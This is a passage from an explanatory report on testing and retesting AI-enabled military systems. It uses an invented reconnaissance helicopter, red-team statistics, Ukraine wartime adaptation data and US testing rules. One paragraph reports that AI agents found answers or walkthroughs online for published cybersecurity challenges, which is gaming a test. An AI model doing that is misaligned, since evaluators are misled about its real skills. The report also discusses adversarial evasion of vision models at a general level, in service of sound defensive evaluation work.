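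Evidence for a constant rate is mixed. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from experiments in which people broke into computers. It divided an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase, in which attackers have to invent new methods. The times between breaches in the standard phase fitted a constant rate, but Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to be much rarer in the other two phases.

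In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, Holm (2014) analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Two other distributions fit the data significantly better than one that assumes a constant rate of compromise, and the time to the next compromise tended to shorten with each successful one.

We can't tell from the invented data which model is right for the helicopter. After hour 23, the two remaining teams worked a combined 34 more hours without success. Under the constant-rate model, they would go that long without success 43 per cent of the time. The teams may have been close to a discovery or may have run out of ideas on the first day.

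Enemy teams can share what they learn. The 40-hour mean describes how long it takes to discover a trick, so it stops being useful after a team has found one and told the others.

### Flaws that nobody found

The third calculation uses a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can do the same with two red teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in the invented helicopter, the other finds 15, and six are on both lists.

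The second team found six of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30 per cent. If it found 30 per cent of all flaws, its 15 imply a total of 50:

```
estimated total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50
found by either team = 20 + 15 − 6 = 29
still unfound = 50 − 29 = 21
```

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With five shared flaws it would be 60, and with seven it would be about 43. The two teams also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw, which is easier if they file their findings under the same classes and entries.

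The method assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that the number of flaws does not change. Teams with the same training look in the same places, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Obvious flaws have the same effect. If any competent team would have found the six shared flaws, the useful evidence is the 14 flaws that only one team found and the nine that only the other found. Those two sets do not overlap, so the method cannot set an upper limit on how many difficult flaws remain.

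An adaptive opponent breaks the remaining assumption, because a new kind of netting can create a flaw that did not exist when the teams were looking. The manufacturer's retraining every three months can also create new flaws. The count also treats all flaws alike, while an enemy cares most about the one that hides every truck. The figure of 21 is therefore best used as a warning not to assume that the helicopter has few flaws left once the army has repaired all 29 known ones.

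Some researchers doubt that anyone can measure security this way. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* cites Verendel's extensive survey of research from before 2008, which concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis". The three calculations are still worth doing because they show how little a small test can rule out, but testers make a mistake when they treat the figures as predictions about an enemy.

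### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as five teams for 40 hours each. It is easy to plan, and nobody can manipulate it once testing starts. But testing ends when the budget runs out, whatever state the helicopter is in, so the report has to give the budget alongside the findings.

Testers can also stop when no new flaw has appeared for a set period. Suppose a team has been finding a flaw every ten hours on average. At that rate, a gap of 30 hours would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so such a gap suggests that the rate has dropped. But it may have dropped because the team is stuck, as some of the trained Go opponents were. Before stopping, testers can bring in a new team for a few days to see whether it finds more flaws.

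The army can base its decision on a threshold for acceptable risk, such as 95 per cent confidence that teams with a copy of the weights need more than 200 hours on average to succeed. If no team succeeds, meeting that threshold takes about 600 hours of searching under the constant-rate model, or 15 teams for 40 hours each. A single success raises the requirement to about 950 hours. The threshold should also reflect how much time the enemy has. If an enemy laboratory has three months before the next software update, each of its engineers has about 500 working hours, so a 200-hour threshold may be too low.

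The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends documenting the risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. It is better to do this before testing starts, because officials who have seen the results will be tempted to choose a threshold the helicopter has already met. They should also decide in advance what to do if the budget runs out before testing is complete. For example, the army could field the helicopter only where a second sensor can confirm its reports.

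Sequential testing builds the stopping rule into the statistics. Suppose the army would accept a helicopter that misses 10 per cent of netted trucks, would reject one that misses 30 per cent, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of either mistake. A test of fixed size needs about 40 trucks. In a sequential one, the testers keep a running score, adding 1.10 for each miss and subtracting 0.25 for each truck found. Each change is the logarithm of how many times as likely that result is with the bad helicopter as with the good one. The testers accept the helicopter if the score falls to −2.94 and reject it if the score reaches +2.94. Twelve finds in a row are enough to accept it, and three misses in a row are enough to reject it. Most tests finish well before 40 trucks.

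This method saves flying hours when the trucks follow a plan, but it works badly in free play because it assumes that the miss rate stays the same. The helicopter could pass in the first twelve flights, before the drivers had learned anything.

### Choosing the conditions to test

Testers also have to decide which conditions to try. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Its guidebook recommends "scientific test and analysis techniques," in which testers break the mission and the system into parts, list every input and output, note which factors they can't control, and build a matrix of test conditions. They then test in rounds and use each round to plan the next.

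Combinatorial designs are one way to build the matrix. They assume that many faults appear when two particular conditions meet, so they test every pair of conditions at least once. If the army wants to vary four factors with three settings each, trying every combination takes 81 flights, but nine are enough to cover every pair.

| Flight | Truck | Light | Height | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the open | Midday | Low | Fields |
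| 2 | In the open | Dusk | Medium | Woods |
| 3 | In the open | Night | High | Village |
| 4 | Under a net | Midday | Medium | Village |
| 5 | Under a net | Dusk | High | Fields |
| 6 | Under a net | Night | Low | Woods |
| 7 | Beside a building | Midday | High | Woods |
| 8 | Beside a building | Dusk | Low | Village |
| 9 | Beside a building | Night | Medium | Fields |

The saving in flights grows with the number of factors. With 13 factors of three settings each, there are about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 flights can cover every pair of settings.

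The nine flights cover all 54 pairs of conditions but only 36 of the 108 possible groups of three. If the software misses netted trucks only at dusk and from low height, none of these flights will reveal it. One flight per pair is also too few to measure a failure rate. Most importantly, the matrix contains only conditions that the testers thought of, and an enemy can introduce others. Testers can partly address this by adding whatever the free-play drivers invent to the next matrix.

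Simulation can fill in many of the missing combinations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues for combining evidence from cheap simulations, laboratory tests and live trials, because live samples are usually too small to generalise from. It also warns that the usual measures of software coverage, such as the share of code lines a test runs, are inadequate for machine learning. A test on a single photograph can run every line of the helicopter's software. The army could simulate all 81 combinations many times, fly the nine, and check whether the simulation predicted the results. If it did not, the simulated flights would be much weaker evidence.

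### How tests wear out

A test loses value each time someone uses its results to make a choice. Suppose the manufacturer produces ten versions of the helicopter's software, all of which truly find 90 per cent of vehicles, and scores each on the same 500 pictures. The scores will differ by chance, and the best will be about 92 per cent on average. If the manufacturer delivers that version with its score, the army will expect it to find about 92 per cent of vehicles when it actually finds 90.

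Published tests lose their value faster because AI models can find the answers online. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, examined how AI agents solved 40 published cybersecurity challenges. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had got the answer or a walkthrough online in three cases, and o3, an older OpenAI model, in one. Anyone reading only the scores would have credited both models with skills they hadn't used.

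Engineers fit software to a test more slowly when the test office withholds the cases and tells the manufacturer only whether each version passed. Each extra detail helps them. If the office reports that the failures were mostly trucks in snow, the next version will probably do better on those pictures, but the office can no longer use them to tell whether it also does better on snow in general. The office should then give the snow pictures to the manufacturer as training data and collect new ones for testing.

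The Department of Defense also advises testers to update test data regularly as operating conditions and threats change. New pictures make scores harder to compare over time, but testers can run one version of the software on both the old and new sets to see how much of any change in the score comes from the pictures.

Red teams also become less effective over time. A team that tests the helicopter every quarter gets faster at its favourite attacks and less likely to look for others, and the engineers learn what it tends to try. Similarly, the defended Go program did much worse against an opponent from outside its training loop. NIST recommends red-teaming contests to keep security evaluations from falling behind real attackers.

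An army can rotate its teams for the same reason, but a completely new team spends its first days learning how the helicopter works, and its results are hard to compare with the last team's. Keeping half the members each time is a reasonable compromise. The returning members can check whether old attacks still work while the newcomers search without seeing the old reports. The two groups' separate lists of flaws also provide the data for the capture-recapture estimate.

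### Wording the conclusion

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three types of claim that people often confuse. A descriptive claim reports what happened in the test, an inferential claim extends the result to cases outside the test, and an evaluative claim judges whether the system is good or safe. Claims of each type about the five invented teams might read as follows.

| Type | Wording | What it depends on |
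|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Three of five teams with the weights hid a truck within 40 hours | Accurate records |
| Inferential | About 63 per cent of similar teams with the same access would do so | The constant-rate model, and teams that represent others |
| Evaluative | The helicopter is too easy to deceive for use on its own | All of that, plus a judgement about the mission and the enemy |

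"Robust" is an evaluative word that people often use as if it were descriptive. Suppose the manufacturer repairs the helicopter's software and five new teams then fail to hide a truck from it in 40 hours each. The report could call the helicopter robust, but it would be more informative to say, "Five teams, each with a copy of the weights and 40 hours, failed to hide a truck from the March software. They could change the scene but not the radio links or the training data." A commander who reads this knows that the tests did not cover jamming or an enemy with three months to work on an attack.

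An analyst can also draw two conclusions from the longer sentence. Two hundred hours without a success support a mean time to a break of more than about 67 hours, at 95 per cent confidence and under the constant-rate model. There is also fairly good evidence that the repair helped. If it had made no difference, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of all three breaks falling in the 120 hours before it. But that comparison assumes the new teams were as skilled as the old ones, which is another reason to record their experience.

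Vague findings of weakness are also a problem, because "vulnerable to adversarial attack" could describe almost any vision software. An officer needs to know that a printed board costing a few dollars halves the unit's reports at low height, or that the attack worked only when the attacker had the model's weights and a week of computing.

### Assurance cases

A fielding decision depends on more than one test, and an assurance case is a written argument that combines the evidence. It states a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains how the evidence supports each one. The Department of Defense recommends this method for autonomous systems and advises developers to list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false.

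Suppose the helicopter's programme manager claims that the unit will find at least 80 per cent of enemy trucks. One supporting claim is that the software finds trucks in ordinary conditions, and the evidence for it is the held-out pictures and the control trucks in the five-day trial. Another is that the software still finds trucks when infantry try to hide them. The trial contradicts this second claim, because the unit reported only 47 per cent of the free trucks on the last day. The manager then has to improve the helicopter or limit the claim to trucks whose drivers aren't hiding them. The limited claim is much less attractive, but the evidence supports it.

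In the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, the main claim for any AI system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates "within its defined scope". This limit is sensible because nobody can promise anything about conditions they have never considered. But an adaptive opponent can move the system outside its scope without making the claim false. If the scope excludes trucks beside buildings, for example, the claim stays true even when the enemy parks every truck beside a building. The scope should therefore describe what the enemy is likely to do, and testers should treat any easy way for the enemy to push the system outside it as a defeater.

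The Department of Defense acknowledges several drawbacks of assurance cases. They take a lot of time and money to write and maintain, and they become hard to manage for complicated systems. It is also difficult to say how confident to be in the whole argument, especially when parts of it depend on judgement. Suppose a case has five supporting claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, reviewers should be only about 77 per cent sure of the main claim, though a diagram showing five well-supported claims can easily make it look more certain.

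A more basic objection is that the developer writes the case. The developer usually knows the system best but also wants approval, so it tends to look for evidence that supports the claim and to list only defeaters it can answer. A long document can also make thin evidence look thorough, and a busy official may check that every box has a reference without reading the references. Red teams can counter this by writing defeaters themselves. The five invented teams could contribute "a skilled team with the weights can hide a truck in six hours", and the developer would have to produce a test that answers it or accept a narrower claim. This works only if the official who approves the case can refuse to sign while a defeater is unanswered.

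## Retesting after a system is fielded

Test results for the hypothetical helicopter's March software lose most of their value when the manufacturer replaces that software in June. They may go out of date sooner if enemy drivers find a new trick in April. The Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to need more testing after units accept them, because engineers can't test everything beforehand and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The department recommends collecting performance data and soldiers' comments, running regular trials in realistic conditions, and having red teams attack the version in service.

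### The retesting loop

For the helicopter, the work would run in a loop:

1. Units record what the helicopter reports, and analysts compare this with what other sources found in the same area.
2. Analysts look for changes that are too large to put down to luck.
3. If a change meets a retest trigger, a condition set in advance, testers have to test the helicopter again.
4. Testers rerun the old cases to see whether anything has got worse.
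5. A red team, with free-playing drivers if time allows, looks for new ways to beat the current version.
6. An official approves the version, restricts its use, or sends units back to an earlier one.

Monitoring a fielded system is difficult because a truck that the software misses leaves no record. If reported sightings fall from twelve a day to six, the enemy may have learned to hide or may have left. To tell which, analysts need an independent count, such as the number of vehicles that ground patrols or radar found in an area that a helicopter using the software had just searched.

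Suppose testers can check 20 vehicles a week, and a helicopter normally misses 10 per cent of them. If five or more misses in a week trigger a retest, chance alone will cause one about twice a year. If the enemy's tricks raise the miss rate to 30 per cent, the chance of a retest being triggered in the first week is 76 per cent. Raising the threshold to six misses cuts false alarms to about one every 20 months, but lowers the chance of catching the change in the first week to 58 per cent.

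The count also leaves out any truck that hid from the patrols and the radar too. An enemy who finds a very good trick may save it for an offensive, using it so rarely until then that the miss rate barely changes. A red team is the only part of the loop that could find such a trick before the offensive.

Returning units to an earlier version is quick if the army has kept that version and the helicopters can still run it. This makes sense when an update has introduced a fault, but much less sense when the army issued the update because the enemy had beaten the old version, since the old weakness would return.

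### What should trigger a retest

American rules already provide for follow-on operational tests after a modification, a new threat or a drop in performance. The table lists five narrower triggers for retesting the invented helicopter.

| Trigger | Cost | False alarms and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A night of computing for the old cases and some range time for new attacks, four times a year | Most updates change little, so testers may start to wave them through |
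| New sensor | New labelled images and new flights, because the old video came from a different camera | Few false alarms, but a supplier may change a part without telling the army |
| New region | Several weeks to collect and label local images | A new province may look like the last one, while the same fields look different after harvest |
| Observed enemy countermeasure | An urgent trial with copies of the countermeasure, which takes crews away from other work | Rumours, operators' mistakes and bad luck can all look like a countermeasure, and nobody reports one that works unnoticed |
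| Time elapsed | A fixed bill, even if nothing has changed | Short intervals produce many empty retests, and long ones give the enemy months |

Changes to other hardware, not only sensors, should also trigger retesting. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 bombs dropped by aircraft hit their targets despite Russian jamming. Ukrainian officials said a version adapted for ground launch was ineffective by comparison. Jamming was probably only part of the reason, but the air-dropped bomb's success was a poor guide to how the adapted version would perform.

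An army can run fewer full retests if developers keep critical software, such as flight control, separate from the rest. The Department of Defense calls this code isolation. A change to a less important part then needs only a small test, so the helicopter's map display could change without a new flight trial. Code isolation helps much less with the vehicle-finding model, because retraining on snow pictures can alter parameters that the model also uses to find trucks in summer.

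### How fast opponents adapt in Ukraine

How often to retest depends on how quickly the enemy adapts, and the best public evidence on that comes from the war in Ukraine. Most of it concerns jamming, missiles and drones, and little of it covers enemies fooling an AI model, so it is more useful for estimating how fast an opponent adapts than for identifying a vehicle detector's weaknesses.

Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, is one of a few cases with measurements. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reports that the shell's hit rate in Ukraine fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, over nearly 3,000 shells. Ukraine blamed Russian jamming in its assessment, and also warned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody saw where many of them landed. Kyiv Post adds that crews may have skipped some of the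 time-consuming programming the shell needs. The hit rate fell ninefold while the cost of each successful strike rose about sixfold, so the two sets of figures don't quite agree, but the fall was large on either measure.

Ukraine first used the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, The Washington Post reports. The fix took about three months and Russia's response about two. Even so, the hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year, so a countermeasure can seriously reduce a weapon's accuracy without making it useless.

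Monthly averages for missile defence can easily mislead. The Moscow Times (2025) reports a Financial Times analysis in which Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September. A monitor published with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, put the August rate at 44 per cent. *Iskander*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine shot down 67 of 179 missiles (37 per cent) from June to September and 14 of 78 (18 per cent) in the first 24 days of October.

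The autumn decline in Ukraine's ballistic missile interception rate may not reflect a sudden Russian advance. Six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 summer interceptions, and in 36 of the 50 summer attacks Ukraine stopped no ballistic missiles at all. Earlier in 2025 it had shot down only 20 of 128, which is close to the October rate. RUSI considers a steeper flight path or better decoys plausible explanations for the decline but says neither is proven. An army that used the monthly average to trigger retests would have had good reason to investigate in the autumn, but no clear idea of what to test.

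Defenders adapt too. In April 2024, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, a Ukrainian state agency opened a competition for drones that could intercept targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. Russia later turned to jet-powered attack drones, partly to get past these interceptors. An interceptor that met the 2024 requirement could still have failed against these faster drones, and nearly half of them were getting through at the start of summer 2026. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) notes that a few months later Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping 77.4 per cent.

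The General Staff was reporting on its own side's success, and official claims of this sort need checking. The Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia’s upgraded jet drones* quotes Ukraine's defence minister as saying that the interception rate for strike drones doubled in the first four months of 2026. But the monitor had put that rate at 80 per cent in October 2025, which is too high to double. Unless the rate fell sharply over the winter, he was probably describing something narrower, such as the share that interceptor drones shot down.

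In autumn 2025 Russian commanders took advantage of the weather. They waited for thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and then sent armoured vehicles forward. David Axe, a journalist writing for the think tank CEPA, describes how Ukraine fitted many more drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month. Axe credits the cameras, though other things also changed on the front that month.

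Analysts' estimates are more common than measurements. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) gives the most precise series but cites no source. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* gives one of the slower figures.

| Who made the estimate | Time | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Patt, Hudson Institute, in Kyiv Post | About two weeks | How long a new weapon works at its best before countermeasures appear |
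| The same | About three months | How long a radio lasts before it needs reprogramming or replacing |
| Samuel Bendett, CNA, in CEPA | Two weeks to three months | The cycle of new drones and new defences against them |
| The Strategist | Seven months in 2022, four to six weeks by early 2025 | How long new technology stays in service |
| Defense.info | Three to six months | How far Russian changes lag behind Ukrainian innovations |
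| Ukrainian officials, in The Washington Post | Within a year | When weapons that still worked in spring 2024 would lose their effect |

These estimates are more compatible than they look because they measure different intervals. A first countermeasure may appear on one part of the front after two weeks and take three months to spread. In the JDAM case, the first trouble came after weeks and the second after two months, which fits this range. For planning, an army could reasonably assume that the enemy needs one to three months to counter equipment it meets every day, and longer for equipment it seldom sees.

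### Getting results back to the makers

Front-line units often notice a new countermeasure first, so it matters greatly whether their reports reach someone who can act on them. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent quoted by CEPA, attributes Ukraine's speed to very close contact between developers and soldiers.

Ukraine also collects results through a program in which drone pilots earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. According to The Strategist, this shows commanders which units do well and supplies data for training AI models. But pilots earn nothing for vehicles they fly past, so unless units also send in video of failed flights, the next detector will be trained mostly on targets that the last one could already find.

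Feedback can also be slow in the same two countries. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they reported the Excalibur problem and got no response from Washington, which later stopped supplying the shells. An American official replied that solutions sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Within Ukraine, a volunteer group told The Strategist that certifying a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months, although the group had written the certification criteria itself.

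Some makers have responded to jamming by sending drones their commands through a long optical fibre. These drones have no radio link to jam, as the Lowy Institute notes. An enemy then has to attack them another way, such as by cutting the fibre, so a retest should test for those attacks instead of repeating the jamming trials.

### Counting the weeks of exposure

The date of a retest affects how long a fielded system stays vulnerable. In a hypothetical timeline, the army fields a new version of the helicopter's software in week 0, and enemy drivers find a trick that beats it in week 8. Testers discover the trick at the scheduled retest in week 26, and the manufacturer needs six weeks to repair the software, test it and send it out. The helicopter is exposed from week 8 to week 32, or 24 of the 32 weeks.

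If instead analysts notice the change in week 12 and the repair takes two weeks, the exposure runs from week 8 to week 14, or 6 weeks of 14. The general formula is:

```
share of time exposed = (d + r) / (c + d + r)
```

Here c is the number of weeks the enemy takes to find a trick, d is the delay before the army notices, and r is the repair time. The table shows the effects of noticing early and repairing quickly separately.

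| Case | Trick found by enemy | Army learns of it | Repair in service | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retest, six-week repair | Week 8 | Week 26 | Week 32 | 24 of 32 weeks (75%) |
| Scheduled retest, two-week repair | Week 8 | Week 26 | Week 28 | 20 of 28 weeks (71%) |
| Early notice, six-week repair | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 18 | 10 of 18 weeks (56%) |
| Early notice, two-week repair | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 14 | 6 of 14 weeks (43%) |
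| Red team finds it first, six-week repair | Week 8 | Week 4 | Week 10 | 2 of 10 weeks (20%) |

In this example early notice shortens exposure far more than a quick repair does, because the 18-week wait for the scheduled retest is the longest delay. The percentages cover periods of different lengths, so a comparison over the same 32 weeks is fairer. If the drivers need another eight weeks to find a new trick after each repair, an army with early notice and two-week repairs is exposed in weeks 8 to 14 and again in weeks 22 to 28, a total of 12 weeks. That is half the exposure of the army that waited for its scheduled retest.

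The formula assumes that the army learns of a trick only after the enemy has started using it. A red team can find the trick earlier, which makes d negative. If the team finds it in week 4, even the slow six-week repair leaves only two weeks of exposure. If the team finds it by week 2, the repair is finished before the drivers first try the trick, so it fails. They then have to look for another, and may not know why the first one failed.

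This works only if the red team finds the trick that the enemy goes on to use. In the earlier helicopter example, the second of two invented teams found 30 per cent of the first team's flaws. If a red team has the same 30 per cent chance of finding the enemy's trick in time, and the army otherwise needs six weeks to notice and repair the flaw, the army is exposed for an average of 0.7 × 6, or 4.2 weeks. That is a useful reduction, but the army still needs monitoring for the other 70 per cent of cases.

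### The evaluation harness of March 2026

Retesting every version by hand would take more testers than most armies have. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to an AI model, runs it through a set of tests and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the project was called Mystic Depot and that replies were due by 24 March.

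The idea had a forerunner. In 2024 researchers at Virginia Tech had studied a similar tool for the Pentagon test office, in Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024). DIU wanted something that many programmes could use, on ordinary, secret and top-secret networks, including networks with no outside connection. It asked for several functions that a retesting loop needs:

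- Continuous assessment: the harness would take in new models as developers released them and test them automatically against benchmarks for particular missions.
- Degraded networks: it would simulate weak, interrupted or missing connections in a way that testers could repeat exactly.
- Automated red-teaming: it would run hostile prompts and known patterns of attack.
- Comparison with people: experts would compare how well people, AI, and people using AI perform the same task.

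DIU asked for benchmarks that developers could not easily game. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks had to adapt as requirements and models changed, and vendors had to set fair baselines using open models. Peck reports in Military Times that the harness must not favour any vendor or type of model.

As reported, the red-teaming requirement would let a vendor either replay a stored list of attacks or build an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues got very different scores when they tried both methods on the same language models. The simulated network has a similar limit. It can drop the link for ten minutes in the same way for every model, which makes comparisons fair, but a jamming crew would choose when to cut the link.

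The request for hostile prompts also suggests that DIU was thinking mainly of language models. Such a harness could run the hypothetical helicopter's new software on old video overnight, with radio dropouts included in the test. It could not show the army what happens when a driver tries something that isn't in any of the videos.

As of early December 2026, neither office seems to have announced a contract or published results. The Pentagon may have made an award without publicising it, or it may have dropped the project. For now, Mystic Depot is evidence that officials saw the need for continuous retesting, and it shows what they thought the tool should do.

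### Objections to continuous retesting

Retraining can bring back old flaws. The Department of Defense recommends continuous testing partly to catch such regressions, and testers can do this by rerunning old tricks. But as the collection of old tricks grows, false alarms become more likely. If the army has 40 groups of old cases, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking worse after an update through luck alone, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. Testers can deal with this with little extra work by retesting any suspicious group on fresh pictures and holding up the update only if the second result is also bad.

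A second objection is that an automated suite becomes a fixed test, which grows less useful as developers tune their models to it. In *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) gave related advice, telling testers to keep adjusting the split between training and test data, revise their measures, and save some data for later because the first split would almost certainly be wrong. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

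A retest that only runs the existing suite won't cover the enemy's next new attack, even if the suite includes exclusive data. An army could set aside a fixed part of each retest, say 40 hours of a red team's time, for attacks that are not yet in the suite.

The hardest objection is that constant updates leave no stable version to certify. Suppose the helicopter gets new software every 13 weeks, and a full retest with free play takes five weeks to fly and analyse. If the army holds each update until the retest is finished, units fly the old version for five extra weeks, perhaps while the enemy is beating it. If it releases the update at once, units fly an incompletely tested version for five weeks in every 13. With monthly updates, units would replace each version before its full retest was finished. The Pentagon's push to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of their release leaves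 even less time.

The Department of Defense concedes that its own policy does not always support continuous testing, that contracts for such testing are hard to arrange, and that the testing becomes more difficult as systems grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department also lacks standard, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, so a programme that retested constantly might have no agreed standard to test against.

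An army can reduce the problem by matching the test to the change. Every update would have to pass the overnight suite and a short red-team search. One company would then fly it for two weeks while the others kept the old version. The full free-play trial would follow only after a retest trigger or on every second update. Some versions would therefore reach every unit without a full trial, and the official who approves them should know which ones.

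The approval could name the software version, the conditions it covers and an expiry date. A unit in contact with the enemy is unlikely to ground its only reconnaissance drone because the approval has expired, so its commander would need the power to extend it in writing, for a few weeks at a time.

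## Who must test, under which rules, and who can stop a fielding

An approval that expires is useful only if some official can refuse to renew it. In the United States, the power to refuse depends on where a rule comes from. Congress sets some testing requirements by law. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, sets others in directives and manuals that it can change or waive itself. It also publishes guidebooks, which are only advice.

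| Rule | What it demands | Force | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | An initial operational test before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production, and live-fire tests | Law | Congress; the Secretary can waive the full live-fire test but must explain why |
| Manual 5000.101 | Withheld test data, attacks on the AI and a plan for testing after fielding | Pentagon order | The Pentagon test office, for systems it oversees |
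| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of certain autonomous weapons before development and before fielding | Pentagon order | The department, which must then tell Congress |
| 2025 guidebooks | Methods for developmental testing | Advice | Any programme |

### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the most detailed of these rules and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies whichever buying route a programme takes, so it would cover the invented helicopter, which is probably too small for the statutory gates.

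Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets, and the manual adds a fourth, the independent test set. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both measure the model the same way. The independent test set shares no items with the other three, and the developers never see it. It has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. The operational test agency withholds this set with the help of a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager and the testers appoint together.

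The army's test agency might test the helicopter's software on withheld video, shot in a region where the manufacturer has never filmed. That would stop the manufacturer from tuning the software to the test, but the test would still be fixed.

The survivability rules cover opponents by requiring tests to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation means questioning a system to get information out of it. The manual defines evasion as any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, which is broad enough to include nets and barns as well as printed patterns. Its glossary oddly defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, whereas security researchers usually mean stealing information about a model. A programme that followed the glossary literally could skip the case in which an enemy laboratory copies a model's weights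 from a crashed helicopter.

The manual's wording is weaker elsewhere. Testers who examine the AI model as a separate component "may" check how it performs under adversarial attack. Operational test plans must account for malicious data poisoning, but the manual doesn't repeat the full list of attacks there. A programme could therefore leave attacks to survivability specialists and omit them from the trial in which an ordinary unit flies the mission. Only a mission trial shows how far the operators make up for the software's mistakes or add to them.

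The rules on access are stronger. The programme manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the testers are to help write contracts that secure access to the architecture and trained parameters. A red team that has all of this can run a full-access search. Without such a contract clause, the manufacturer could refuse to hand over the parameters after the army had already paid for the helicopter.

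The manual sets no minimum number of hours or level of skill for the attackers, and it contains no instruction to attack again after a repair. A team could therefore probably meet its requirements by repeating ten old attacks.

It does reject static certification. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger further testing after fielding, and the test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to recheck as sensors, data and threats change. Testers must also help units detect drift in the data and return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. But the programme manager drafts the triggers and has an obvious interest in choosing ones that are seldom met. If the Pentagon test office oversees the programme, it reviews the test strategy and can object. The helicopter would probably have no such reviewer.

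The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until testers have suitable procedures. It therefore covers the helicopter's vehicle detector, but not an AI pilot that learned by trial and error or a language model that drafts battle plans. The department's general instruction on operational testing still applies to the excluded systems, but their testers have no binding procedures written for their kind of AI.

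The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date and no recorded changes.

### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The department says the revision clarified which weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group now assembles the papers but senior reviewers still make the decision.

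These reviewers come closest to having a veto over a particular system. They can reject it before the department has spent much on it, and again before troops receive it.

An earlier version of the directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed enemy countermeasures such as jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. Such a failure could lead to an "unintended engagement", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack.

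The directive would not cover the hypothetical helicopter, because it carries no weapon and reports to a person. But if a decoy fools the software and the operator passes the report on, artillery may fire at a farm lorry. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A broader definition could bring targeting software under senior review, but it would also send many more systems to the same few reviewers.

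The Secretary must now notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The provision amends the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, so it is apparently part of the fiscal 2026 one. Congress can then object, but possibly not until a month after the waiver takes effect.

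### Guidebooks, tenets and empty posts

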